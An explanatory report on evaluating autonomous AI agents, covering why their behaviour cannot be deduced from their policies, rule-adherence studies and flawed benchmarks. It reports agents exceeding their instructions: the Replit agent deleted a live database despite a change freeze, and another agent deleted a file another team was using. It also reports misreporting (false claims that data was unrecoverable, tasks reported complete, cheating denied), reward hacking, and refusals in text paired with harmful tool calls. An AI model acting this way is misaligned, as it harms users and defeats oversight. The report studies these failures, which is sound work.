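# Evaluating autonomous AI systems whose behaviour cannot be deduced from their stated policies

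## What does it mean that behaviour cannot be deduced from a policy?

An autonomous AI system, often called an agent, is software that pursues a goal by choosing its own actions, each based on the results of earlier ones. Most current agents consist of a large language model connected to software tools. The model reads a task, calls a tool such as a database or a payment service, reads the result and makes the next call, sometimes for hundreds of steps. Delivery robots and self-driving cars are agents too. Evaluating an agent means finding out whether it will behave acceptably when used as its owners intend.

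Anyone who knows the rules of arithmetic can predict what a pocket calculator will display, but knowing an agent's rules is not enough to predict how it will behave. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, write that the behaviour of language-model agents "cannot be exhaustively predicted from their design" and that researchers have to observe it and experiment on it, as they do with animals and people. They argue for this position but offer no proof. Part of the claim follows from their definition of behaviour as the patterns of action that arise between an agent and its environment, because a description of the agent leaves the environment out. How much more there is to the claim depends on what "policy" means and what counts as deducing something from one.

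### Three things called a policy

A *control policy* is the mapping, usually learned in training, from what a system has observed so far to what it does next. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the settings in which developers train and test agents, defines it as a function that takes the history of an interaction and returns a probability for each possible action. In a language-model agent, this function is stored in the model's parameters, the billions of numbers adjusted in training. *Agent Behavior Maps* (2026), which presents a way to compare agents without running them, treats an agent as a model plus a harness, the program that controls how much of the history the model receives and in what form. The same model may choose a different action if the harness gives it less of the history.

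A *written policy* is a set of rules in ordinary language that developers or operators give the system. It may be a long public specification of how a company's models should behave, or a system prompt, which is the set of standing instructions an operator places before a user's request.

A *self-stated policy* is the set of rules a system gives when asked which rules it follows. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026) collected such statements from four models on 45 categories of harmful request, and found that the models' behaviour contradicted some of them.

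Behaviour would follow from a self-stated policy only if the statement were a complete and true description of the control policy. But the statement is itself an output of the control policy, produced in reply to one particular question, and nothing in the way a model generates text guarantees that the reply matches what the model does elsewhere. Behaviour would follow from a written policy only if it settled the right action in every situation the agent can reach and the control policy complied every time. The control policy comes closest to determining behaviour, because by definition it fixes the probability of every action after every history, but even complete knowledge of it would not be enough to deduce what the agent will do.

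### The policy's share and the environment's share

The missing half is the environment: everything the agent acts on and receives input from, including tools, data, people and other agents. Call the whole sequence of observations, actions and results in one run a trajectory, and write it $\tau$. Let $o_t$ be the observation at step $t$, $a_t$ the action, and $h_t$ the history up to that point. The probability of a trajectory of $T$ steps is then

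$$P(\tau) = \rho(o_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \pi(a_t \mid h_t)\; E(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t)$$

Here $\rho(o_0)$ is the probability of the starting observation, $\pi(a_t \mid h_t)$ is the probability that the control policy picks action $a_t$ after history $h_t$, and $E(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t)$ is the probability that the environment then returns observation $o_{t+1}$. This product is standard. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introduction to training agents by reward, and *BACAM* (2026), on merging language-model agents, both use it with slightly different notation. *BACAM* also includes a factor for the reasoning text that a model writes before each action.

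Suppose a tester knows the control policy completely and the policy is deterministic, so that after any history one action has probability 1. Every $\pi$ on a path the agent can take then equals 1, which leaves only the environment probabilities in the product. Without them, the tester cannot tell how often the agent will end up on a good path or a bad one.

Knowing the control policies is enough to answer some questions. *Agent Behavior Maps* points out that when two agents work in the same environment, the environment factors cancel from the ratio of their probabilities for any given trajectory. A tester can therefore calculate how much likelier one agent is than the other to produce that trajectory without knowing the environment's probabilities. The tester cannot calculate success rates this way, because they are sums over all the trajectories an agent might produce, and the environment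 factors do not cancel from those sums.

Behaviour also becomes harder to predict as the number of steps grows. An agent that takes the expected action 99% of the time at each step will stay on the expected path through 100 steps only about 37% of the time, even if the environment behaves exactly as assumed. A departure at step 3 also changes the history on which every later choice depends.

### A payment agent

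Suppose an agent has to charge 10,000 customers once each, through a payment service it reaches over a network. Its written policy contains the rule "never charge a customer twice" and the procedure "retry if no confirmation arrives". Assume the control policy carries out the procedure perfectly. It sends a charge, waits, moves on to the next customer if a confirmation arrives, and sends the charge again if none does.

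If confirmations never go missing, silence always means that the charge failed, so the agent is right to retry and nobody pays twice. If the network instead loses 2% of confirmations after successful charges, the agent retries in those cases too, and about 200 of the 10,000 customers pay twice (about four of them pay a third time, because the second confirmation is also lost). In the formula, the probability of retrying after silence is 1 in both cases, but the probability of silence after a successful charge rises from 0 to 0.02. The agent and its rules are the same on both networks, but on the second the procedure breaks the rule, and nobody could have discovered this from the text of the procedure or the rule.

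Engineers have known about this problem for decades. Leach's *Designing robust and predictable APIs with idempotency*, written for the payments company Stripe, lists three ways a request can fail: the connection never opens, the call breaks off midway, or the call succeeds but the connection breaks before the reply arrives. In the last two cases, the sender cannot tell whether a retry is safe. Leach's remedy is an idempotency key, a unique label that the sender attaches to the request and to every retry. If the service receives the same key twice, it returns the first result instead of charging again. When the service supports these keys and the agent attaches them, "retry if no confirmation arrives" is a safe procedure even though the network is still unreliable.

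The same models can be almost flawless or quite unreliable at avoiding duplicate actions, depending on what the network does. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine models in 25,930 runs on a simulated set of services, including billing, and injected faults at chosen moments. Most tasks asked for each action to happen exactly once. When a request had succeeded and only its confirmation was lost, the six strongest models duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs, because they checked the records before retrying. They duplicated it in 56% of runs when the original request was still in transit and landed later, and in 74% when the network delivered the request twice. These rates apply only when the fault occurs, so they don't estimate how often agents double-charge people in practice.

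Better judgement would not have enabled the models to always finish the job without duplicating requests still in transit. Li proves this by comparing two cases. In one, the request has been lost and will never take effect; in the other, it will take effect after a long delay. Until it does, every check returns the same result in both cases, so an agent cannot tell them apart. An agent that finishes the job in the first case must eventually resend the request, so it will also resend it in the second and duplicate the action. An agent can avoid this only if the delay has a known limit or the service recognises repeated requests. When Li changed the simulated services so that every request could carry a key, the duplicate rate across the faults tested fell from 28% to 4%, with the models unchanged.

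### Further obstacles

The payment agent has a control policy that fits in one line. Real agents are harder, for several reasons that tend to occur together.

Nobody can read a learned network the way an engineer reads code. Harel, Marron and Sifakis (2019), in *Autonomics*, contrast conventional programs, which engineers write and annotate so that colleagues can follow them, with neural networks, whose internal workings result from training and often remain a mystery. They expect that even if tools one day extract rules from a large network, those rules will relate to its mechanism quite differently from the way source code relates to the machine code compiled from it. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, report that developers cannot interpret the internal mechanisms of their most advanced models, so they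 evaluate them mainly by observing their responses to selected inputs.

Small features of the input can then matter in ways that no reader of the rules would guess. In *RetryBench*, Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) gave OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Luna a tool call that had timed out, a valid key for retrying it, and an invalid extra key. The tool's stated terms stayed the same throughout. When the extra key was labelled "Alternative key string", Luna correctly reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions. When it was labelled "Candidate recovery key", Luna did so in only 10 of 40. The second label does carry a suggestion, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, and two sibling models made the right choice all 40 times under either label. Still, the rule for a safe retry was a poor guide to Luna's behaviour.

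Written rules also leave cases open. In *Beyond Component Testing*, a review of 262 papers on validating agents, Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) observe that goals such as "escalate appropriately" are partial and depend on context, so testers cannot turn them directly into a list of correct outputs. Harel and colleagues raise similar questions about a fairly simple machine, a robot that parks cars. They ask whether it will notice a child left on the back seat or a pet asleep under the chassis, and what it will do if someone runs after it shouting. Its developers have to convince the public that it will cope with conditions no one has yet thought of. Even "never charge a customer twice" is open to interpretation. Li had to decide whether an agent breaks this rule if it charges someone twice and refunds one payment within a minute, and counted it as a duplicate, though a shop might reasonably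 decide otherwise.

Memory adds another difficulty, because many agents keep notes between sessions. Richard and colleagues point out that such an agent is not the same test object from one week to the next, even when nobody has declared a change to it. The function from histories to actions may be unchanged, but the histories now include months of accumulated notes that no tester tried. If the payment agent has stored a note that confirmations often go missing on Fridays, it may check the ledger only on Fridays.

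Other agents' control policies are also part of the environment term in the formula, so that term can change in response to what the first agent does. Suppose the shop adds a second agent to follow up on unpaid orders. The payment agent charges a customer, but the confirmation is lost. The second agent finds an order with no confirmed payment and charges the customer again. The customer has now been charged twice, although each agent charged them only once and followed its rule.

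### What Rice's theorem rules out

Some writers support the claim with Rice's theorem, a mathematical result that the logician Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951. The theorem concerns properties of what a program does when it runs, rather than how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it has the property.

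The argument relies on the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops. Alan Turing had shown that no algorithm can answer this for all programs. Suppose there were a perfect checker for the property "never charges a customer twice". Take any program $A$ and build a new one that first simulates $A$ in isolation and then, if the simulation stops, charges a customer twice. The new program has this property exactly when $A$ runs for ever, so we could use the checker to determine whether any program stops, which Turing proved impossible. *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior* (2016) extends the theorem to agents, modelled as alternating sequences of perceptions and actions, and concludes that no general automated procedure can verify that an agent absolutely conforms to a set of rules.

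As *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) notes, the theorem rules out a general method, one that works for every program, but leaves open what anyone can establish about a particular program. For example, reading the code of a program that contains no payment command is enough to prove that it will never charge anybody twice. The invented payment agent is nearly as easy to check, since it can charge a customer twice if and only if a confirmation can go missing after a successful charge.

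The theorem also assumes unlimited memory, and real computers are finite. A closed deterministic program with $m$ bits of memory has at most $2^m$ states, so after $2^m$ steps it must have repeated a state and will loop forever. If it has done nothing forbidden by then, it never will. So in principle one can check the program by running it for $2^m$ steps. In practice this takes too long, since even 300 bits, less than forty characters of text, allow about $2 \times 10^{90}$ states. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, proves that a checker that is right about every program of this kind cannot do much better than this in the worst case.

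Those worst cases are peculiar, though, because the program in the proof runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicted. In simulations on 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle found that such difficulties come from adversarial constructions and are not typical. Random programs don't represent trained agents well, so the result is weak evidence about how hard a real agent is to analyse. It is still evidence against treating the theorem as the reason analysis fails. Exact methods already verify some small systems completely.

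For real agents, "cannot be deduced" is therefore mostly a practical claim. The control policy is too large and too opaque to work through by hand, the written rules have gaps, and the environment is only partly known. Partial knowledge of the environment is a different kind of problem from any in Rice's theorem. The checker in Pérez-Acle's proofs has the whole program and a setting that never changes, so its only obstacle is computation. For the payment agent, the computation is trivial, but someone has to measure the rate at which the network loses confirmations, because no analysis of the agent's code will produce that number.

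### Validation and its vocabulary

Engineers distinguish *verification*, which compares a system with a stated specification, from *validation*, which gathers evidence that the system will behave acceptably in its intended use. The payment agent passes verification because it follows its retry procedure exactly, but it fails validation on the lossy network. The results of the two checks differ most easily where nobody has written down what users want. Harel and colleagues remark that some needs stay tacit until users see a working version that does not meet them.

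Either kind of checking requires a *test oracle*, which is a rule, program, model or person that determines whether an observed behaviour is acceptable. For payments, a program that counts the charges per order in the service's own ledger is sufficient. The agent's report is not, because in Li's experiments agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs in which they had duplicated an action.

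An *assurance case* uses the test results. According to Richard and colleagues, it consists of claims about what must hold, evidence that bears on them, and an argument for why evidence from the test conditions supports a claim about the system in service. The shop might claim that fewer than one customer in 10,000 will pay twice, and offer as evidence 10,000 test payments with no duplicates. The argument would be that the live network behaves like the test network. If the test network never loses a confirmation but the live one does, that argument fails even though the test results are accurate. Richard and colleagues hold that for agents the argument is generally the weakest part. They infer this from the assumptions behind 240 documented testing practices they reviewed, drawn mainly from American, British and NATO military sources, and did not test any agents themselves.

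## How far do AI systems depart from the rules they are given or say they follow?

AI systems depart from their rules even when nothing around them goes wrong. Studies report rates of departure from under 1% to about 75%. They compare what a system does with the rules it states about itself, or with the rules its developers and operators have written. Models differ widely on the same test, but part of the spread comes from differences in what each study counted as a rule, a statement and a departure.

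### Rules that models state about themselves

The audit in *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* has three phases. In the first, each model answers five questions about each of 45 categories of request: what it does by default, when it refuses, when it complies, whether phrasing matters, and what its policy is in one sentence. A judge model then sorts the answers into types. An absolute rule commits the model to refusing every request in the category. A conditional rule names exceptions, such as an educational purpose. An adaptive rule has exceptions and also depends on framing, such as whether the user presents the request as fiction. The judge labels an answer opaque if it is too vague to test.

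In the second phase, the models receive test prompts in new conversations that do not include the rules they stated. A program labels each reply as a refusal or compliance by searching for phrases such as "I cannot", and passes mixed replies to the judge model. This phase produced 47,496 observations.

The third phase compares the model's stated rules with its replies. An absolute rule predicts a refusal every time, and the other rules predict a refusal whenever a harmful prompt contains none of the stated exceptions. A model's score in a category is the share of replies that match the rule's prediction, counting only replies for which the rule makes one. The overall score is the average across all categories except the opaque ones.

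| Model | Categories with an absolute rule | Opaque categories | Consistency score | Refusals of original harmful prompts | Refusals of reworded prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20 | 13 | 0.800 | 94% | 75% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 0 | 0.545 | 67% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 34 | 0 | 0.294 | 66% | 14% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 36 | 0 | 0.245 | 56% | 19% |

All four models date from 2024 or 2025 and are now old, so the audit is more useful as a method than as a measure of current systems. Even the method needs care, because the score leaves out categories for which a model gives no testable policy and so doesn't penalise a model for declining to state a rule. OpenAI's o4-mini has the highest score, but it gave no testable policy for 13 of the 45 categories (29%). When asked about hate speech, for example, it replied only that it couldn't share that. Multiplying o4-mini's score by the share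 of categories it did describe lowers it to 0.568, close to GPT-4.1's.

A low score also leaves unclear whether the stated rule or the behaviour is at fault. DeepSeek-V3.1 stated that it refuses all requests for religious proselytising. It then wrote a Facebook post promoting Hinduism and complied with all ten prompts in that category. Many people would find the post harmless and the stated rule absurd. The audit's questions presented each topic as a matter of safety policy and required precise criteria. Avni Mittal, who ran the audit, acknowledges that this format may push models towards more absolute commitments than they would otherwise make.

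The reworded prompts include versions in dialect, with misspellings and in other languages, and refusals fell steeply on them. But the program that labelled the responses used a list of 48 refusal phrases, and the examples Mittal gives are all in English, so it may have counted a refusal written in Chinese as compliance.

The original prompts avoid that problem, and the gap between stated rules and behaviour is still large on them. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B stated a testable rule for every category. Under each type of rule, a model should refuse all the original harmful prompts, but these three refused between 56% and 67% of them.

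### Promises, refusals and actions

A chatbot that misdescribes its own rules misleads the person asking. If an agent makes the same error, an operator may give it access it should not have.

Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, tested whether an agent's promise to follow the rules is informative. They gave three openly available models the same role description and the same notes about past decisions, as an operator would when replacing one model with another. The role description called rules non-negotiable, and the notes recorded times when the agent had resisted pressure to cut corners. In the first of three turns, the agent explained how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure. In the second, it faced a multiple-choice dilemma from one of 12 regulated fields, sometimes with an urgent deadline or an insistent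 manager. In the third, a message challenged its choice.

A judge model rated the strength of the opening commitment from 1 to 5, and every run scored 4 or 5. After the challenge, the agent still ended on a non-compliant option in 2.9% of runs with Gemma4-31B, 5.5% with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and 6.2% with GLM-5.3-Flash. These rates are fairly low, and some of the failures may be misreadings of the rule rather than broken promises. Because every model made the commitment, even in runs without the role description and notes, an operator could not use it to predict which model was more likely to comply.

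In Kang's experiment, the agent made its promise before it knew what it would face. A refusal made in the same session as the action should be a better guide to what the agent does, and it usually is. *Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, 2026) looked for exceptions by sending 30 models clearly unethical workplace requests, such as filtering out female job applicants. It varied the language, social pressure and system prompt across 108 scenarios, for a total of 194,400 trials. Each model had 21 ordinary tools, none harmful in itself, so the harm depended on how the model used them.

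In 16,822 trials, a model called a tool that could change something and supplied at least one meaningful argument. A judge model classed 8.57% of these cases as a "say-do gap", meaning that the model refused or objected in its text but made a tool call to carry out the harmful request. Qwen3-14B, for example, attempted to pay a bribe while objecting that bribery was illegal. When Bonás and colleagues replayed these say-do gap calls in a simulated company, 69.26% changed the company's records or settings. Someone reading only the text could have mistaken those cases for safe refusals.

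The 8.57% is a share of substantive tool calls, not the chance that a refusal is false. It comes to roughly 1,440 cases, or about 0.7% of all completed trials, because the models made no substantive call in most trials. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, produced about 600 of these cases. Llama-4-Scout had the highest share, at 137 of its 272 substantive calls. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 made no substantive calls, so they had no cases to classify.

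The judge's labels are also not fully reliable. One of the researchers labelled 83 Portuguese cases by hand and found that only two thirds of those the judge had called a say-do gap were correctly labelled. The judge also missed some gaps. Correcting for both errors gives an estimated gap rate of 12.89%, with a 95% interval from 4.89% to 24.08%, assuming the judge errs as often in the other four languages as in Portuguese. Three judge models from different companies found the gap at similar rates, between 6.92% and 8.73%, in a shared sample of 607 responses. This agreement is good evidence that the gap exists but weaker evidence of its size, since the judges may make the same mistakes.

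### How much of the gap is a measurement error?

Perhaps the most serious challenge to such findings comes from a study of poker. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) had language models play Texas Hold'em and compared the decision each one reached in its written reasoning with the move it then made. One program inferred the decision from the last phrase it matched, such as "should raise". By this method, Claude Haiku 4.5 contradicted itself in 26.4% of decisions and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in 22.0%. But the models had also written their decision on a separate, labelled line, and when Wang used that line instead, the rates fell to 0.7% and 1.8%.

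Nearly all of the apparent inconsistency came from a crude program misreading the players' responses. A player who writes "I could call here, but raising is stronger" mentions two moves, and such a program will often pick the wrong one. The program also found no decision in about half of Haiku's responses.

Wang's correction matters more for some of the other studies than for others. *Lumen-bench* records the action as a tool call, so nobody has to infer it from prose, but it is less certain whether the accompanying text was really a refusal. The result of Kang and colleagues is more vulnerable to measurement error, because a judge model had to read the agent's final choice out of its answer. They acknowledge that using a single judge does not rule out scoring bias, and with gaps of 3% to 6%, a judge that misread a few answers in every hundred could account for much of the effect. The audit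 of self-stated rules relied on keywords, so its exact scores are not very reliable, but labelling errors would have to be enormous to explain why three models complied with a third or more of the prompts they were supposed to refuse.

Wang also measured the kind of statement closest to the action, since the poker agent writes its decision and then, almost immediately, the command that carries it out. High consistency between the two gives little reason to trust a general promise made before the agent has seen the situation.

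The poker agents can also depart from a stated rule earlier in their reasoning. Wang asked them to write down their estimated chance of winning, the share of the pot they would have to pay to stay in, the rule for comparing the two, and their decision. In one hand, Haiku put its chance of winning at 0.42 and the required share at 0.167. It restated the rule, which was to raise if the first number exceeded the second by more than 0.05, but then called, saying the hand was only marginally strong.

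Haiku misapplied its own rule like this in 11.3% of the decisions that Wang could fully read. In 99.5% of those cases it erred on the cautious side, whereas random arithmetic slips would have gone both ways. The finding doesn't depend on any view of good poker, because Wang compared each decision only with the numbers and rule the agent wrote down. Haiku's stated rule was a noticeably worse guide to its decision than the stated decision was to its next move, for which it was an excellent guide. DeepSeek-Reasoner made the same kind of error in 3.1% of decisions.

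### Rules that developers and operators write

Written policies do influence behaviour, sometimes a great deal. *Lumen-bench* ran every scenario with two system prompts, one of which told the model to weigh requests carefully and refuse unethical ones. Models carried out the harmful request in 2.76% of trials with that instruction and 13.64% without it. But even with the instruction, Llama-3.1-8B took the harmful action in 40.22% of Hindi trials, compared with 1.23% of English ones. Bonás and colleagues had a model translate the scenarios and did not have bilingual people check them systematically, so some of that difference may come from the translation.

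In the poker experiment, putting the decision rule in the system prompt did not reliably make models follow it. Changing the wording had more effect. When Wang added an instruction to apply the rule mechanically and without caveats, Haiku's misapplications fell from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%.

The most ambitious written policies are the specifications that AI companies publish for their models, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, Chan argues that developers should also report how closely their models follow these documents. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes the tests OpenAI has built to measure this. Outside researchers have also measured adherence, and their results look contradictory at first.

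*How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?*, from May 2026, reports rapid improvement. It uses an automated auditor that tries to provoke violations over many turns, searches separately for failures that appear in a single reply, and then checks suspicious transcripts against the relevant constitution or spec. On Anthropic's constitution, the violation rate fell from 15.0% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 2.0% for Sonnet 4.6. On OpenAI's Model Spec, it fell from 11.7% for GPT-4o to 3.6% for GPT-5.2, and the severity of the worst violation found fell from 10 to 7 out of 10.

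*BMMS* (2026), published in November, gives much higher figures for OpenAI's models. It counts only obligations that the Model Spec marks as hard constraints, and it tests whether models keep them under pressure. GPT-4o violated 41.5% of them and the newer GPT-5.5 violated 31.7%. Two models with no connection to the Model Spec violated fewer, 22.0% and 23.2%. The version of GPT-4o tested is sixteen months older than the edition of the Model Spec used, which may help explain its violations, but GPT-5.5 came out after that edition.

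GPT-5.5's rate is almost nine times the rate the May study found for GPT-5.2, but the newer model is probably not nine times worse, because the two studies selected different rules, applied different pressure and scored the results differently. Comparisons within one study are more reliable, and in both studies OpenAI's newer model did better than GPT-4o. Neither rate measures how often users will encounter a violation. Anthropic warns that frequencies from its own audits are only rough, because its search deliberately looks for failures and often tailors scenarios to particular models. It adds that a model may behave differently if it recognises a test.

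Comparing adherence scores across documents is also risky. Every model that *BMMS* tested scored better on Anthropic's constitution than on the Model Spec, including models unrelated to either, so the constitution may simply be easier to satisfy. If so, a company could improve its published adherence rate by writing vaguer or less demanding rules.

### Cheating on tasks

Agents also break unwritten rules. In reward hacking, an agent passes the checks on its work while defeating the purpose of the task, for example by tampering with the program that scores it. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, reports how often 20 recent models reward hack on ordinary tasks. Each model's rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

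OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a cheating rate of 0.8%. Google's models ranged much more widely, with 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon, 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Knowing who made a model is evidently not enough to predict whether it will cheat. Faisal describes one run in which an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It met the literal goal by deleting a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting what it had done.

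An average cheating rate of 8% over 25 scenarios could mean that a model cheats occasionally in all of them, or that it cheats every time in two and never in the other 23. In the second case, an operator whose work resembled either of those two scenarios would see far more cheating than the average suggests.

Cheating is hard to count. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, notes that testers usually depend on human inspection or judge models, both of which can be unreliable. Efroni instead plants known shortcuts in the tasks, so that a program can detect when an agent takes one. This makes detection dependable for the planted shortcuts, though an agent may still find others. NIST, the American standards agency, had people confirm each case of cheating that it reported from older test records, but still cautioned that its figures show what its detection tool found and are not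 an absolute measure of any model.

Asking an AI agent whether it followed the rules is an unreliable way to find out. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and that most would not admit it when questioned.

### The Replit database deletion

One case outside testing occurred in July 2025, when Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit. According to his public posts, the agent deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, although he had ordered a freeze on changes. When asked about it, the agent wrote that it had panicked and had violated the instruction. It also wrote that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin tried and recovered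 it.

The agent could repeat the rule correctly after breaking it, so knowing the rule had not been enough to prevent the deletion. Its claim that it panicked is no better evidence of the cause than any other self-description, and its statement about recovery was false. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would keep development databases separate from live ones. This separation prevents an agent working on the development copy from deleting customer data, even if it ignores an instruction.

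One case cannot show how common such failures are. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents, and a model classified 622 of them as involving destructive actions. Nobody has verified the events, and people rarely post about agents that follow instructions. The reports can help evaluators decide what to test for, but they cannot be used to calculate a failure rate because they don't include the number of sessions in which nothing went wrong.

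## What does a benchmark score say about behaviour in deployment?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a fixed scoring method. Unlike a collection of incident reports, it records successes as well as failures, so it yields a failure rate. But that rate applies to the benchmark's own tasks and environment, and it depends on the benchmark's test oracle. An operator wants to know what the agent will do with other tasks in another environment, and the score helps only to the extent that these resemble the benchmark's.

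### Construct validity

A *construct* is a quality that testers want to measure but cannot observe directly, such as skill at fixing software. A test has *construct validity* to the extent that its scores reflect that quality and not something else. For example, the payment agent's perfect record on a test network that never loses a confirmation would reflect how well the agent follows its procedure, not how often customers will pay twice on the live network.

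*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis et al., 2026) argues that agent benchmarks have limited construct validity and that their scores can be too high or too low. Scores can be too high because any task precise enough to score automatically is also precise enough to train on. Developers now train models on large sets of automatically checked tasks, sometimes on the same software platforms that run the benchmarks. Even if the test tasks stay secret, the training tasks may closely resemble them. Benchmarks also leave out many complications of real work, such as vague requests and systems that other people are changing.

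Scores can be too low because an agent able to do the work may fail for an incidental reason, such as meeting a CAPTCHA (a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots) or exceeding a limit on requests. Benchmarks also give agents smaller budgets than a determined operator might. An experiment in which a group of Claude agents built a compiler cost about $20,000, and nobody can afford to run hundreds of tasks on that scale.

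Kapoor and colleagues mainly want early warning of what agents can do under favourable conditions, and they propose long real-world trials as a complement to benchmarks. Someone validating an agent, however, needs to know what it will usually do. If the websites in the agent's daily work use CAPTCHAs, the failures they cause belong in that person's estimate. A score that includes those failures can therefore be about right as a forecast of the agent's behaviour even if it is too low as a measure of its ability.

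### Scoring errors

A score can also be wrong about the benchmark's own tasks. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) audited 150 runs that benchmarks had scored as failures, in which agents operated websites or desktop software. Two AI models judged every run from its full record, including screenshots. Two groups of people then reviewed 104 of the runs, including all those on which the models disagreed.

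| Benchmark | What the scoring program checks | Failures audited | Correct work rejected | Impossible tasks | Wrong failure marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Final state of a virtual computer | 57 | 8 | 2 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | Answer, web address and page contents | 23 | 5 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | The same, plus images | 23 | 3 | 0 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | Fields in business records | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
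| AssistantBench | Answer against a reference answer | 23 | 0 | 5 | 21.7% |
| All | | 150 | 16 | 7 | 15.3% |

WebArena marked an agent as failing even though it had correctly listed the five book recommendations it had to find. An OSWorld task required the battery level of a virtual computer that had no battery. The samples are small, and the overall share of failure marks found to be wrong has a 95% interval of 10% to 22%. On the 104 runs that all four judges reviewed, the share of failure marks each judge considered wrong ranged from 7.7% to 20.2%. Dong and colleagues did not audit any passes, so their result doesn't establish that the agents' true scores are higher.

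Errors of this kind matter more as agents improve. Suppose 5 of a benchmark's 100 tasks are impossible. Those tasks make up a tenth of the failures for an agent that fails 50 tasks, but more than half for an agent that fails 8. A comparison between two leading models may then depend largely on luck or on knowledge of the test.

SWE-bench Verified, for a time the standard test of coding agents, consists of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives a description of a bug and writes a patch, and hidden tests decide whether the patch passes. When progress slowed, with the top score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, OpenAI, which had published the benchmark, investigated the remaining failures. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently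 in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem.

They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 problems. In 35.5%, the tests required one particular implementation. For example, one test imported a function called `get_annotation`, which wasn't named in the bug description. In 18.8%, the tests checked for things missing from the description, such as two additional bugs in the same function. These percentages don't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked problems on which a strong model struggled. But the 82 flawed problems are already 16% of the benchmark's 500. If nobody could pass those without inside knowledge, the highest possible score without it would be about 84%.

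Some models had been trained on the test material or something close to it, which is called *contamination*. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not explicitly ask for, and the model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from a later version of the software. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about the problems. All three could reproduce details of some of them, and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced one patch, including the line numbers, when given little more than the problem's identifier. The experiment proves that the models had seen some of the problems in training, but it does not show how much this raised their scores. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and *SWE-bench Verified*, a guide to it by the research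 group Epoch AI, now labels it "Flawed".

The hidden tests also accept patches that the projects would not want. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project's code, reviewed 296 AI-written patches without knowing who or what had written them. Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers approved only 68% of these. METR adjusted the AI results to account for this, and maintainers would still have rejected roughly half the patches that passed the tests. The approval rate was on average 24 percentage points below the test score.

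Some rejected patches were only untidy, but others broke something else in the project or didn't fix the bug. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is now old, and the agents couldn't revise their work after criticism, as a human contributor would. METR therefore draws no conclusion about what agents are capable of. It found that people interpreting the score had treated passing the tests as resolving the issue, when for these patches the difference was large.

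METR also looked for the error OpenAI had reported, correct patches that fail the tests, and found it on only 1 of 27 issues. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because OpenAI examined the tests themselves, and searched where bad ones were most likely, whereas METR checked whether particular failed patches were good. With only 27 issues, the true rate could also be as high as 19%. Even if wrongly passed and wrongly failed patches offset each other in the benchmark score, a team that merges a bad patch gains nothing from a good patch that the benchmark wrongly failed on another problem.

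### FrontierCode 2.0

Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* presented the first version of a newer benchmark as a test of whether a maintainer would merge the agent's code. The company, which sells the coding agent Devin, recruited more than 20 open-source developers to write tasks from the projects they maintain, and each task took over 40 hours.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) contrasts its tasks with one from another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0. The instructions for that task list what to build, what to leave out and how the hidden checks work. FrontierCode's requests are less complete, and solutions are graded on what a competent contributor would infer from them. For example, if a user reports a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a parallel part, a thorough agent fixes both. Maintainers also write criteria for design and for following the project's conventions.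 Some criteria are blocking, and a solution that fails any of them scores zero.

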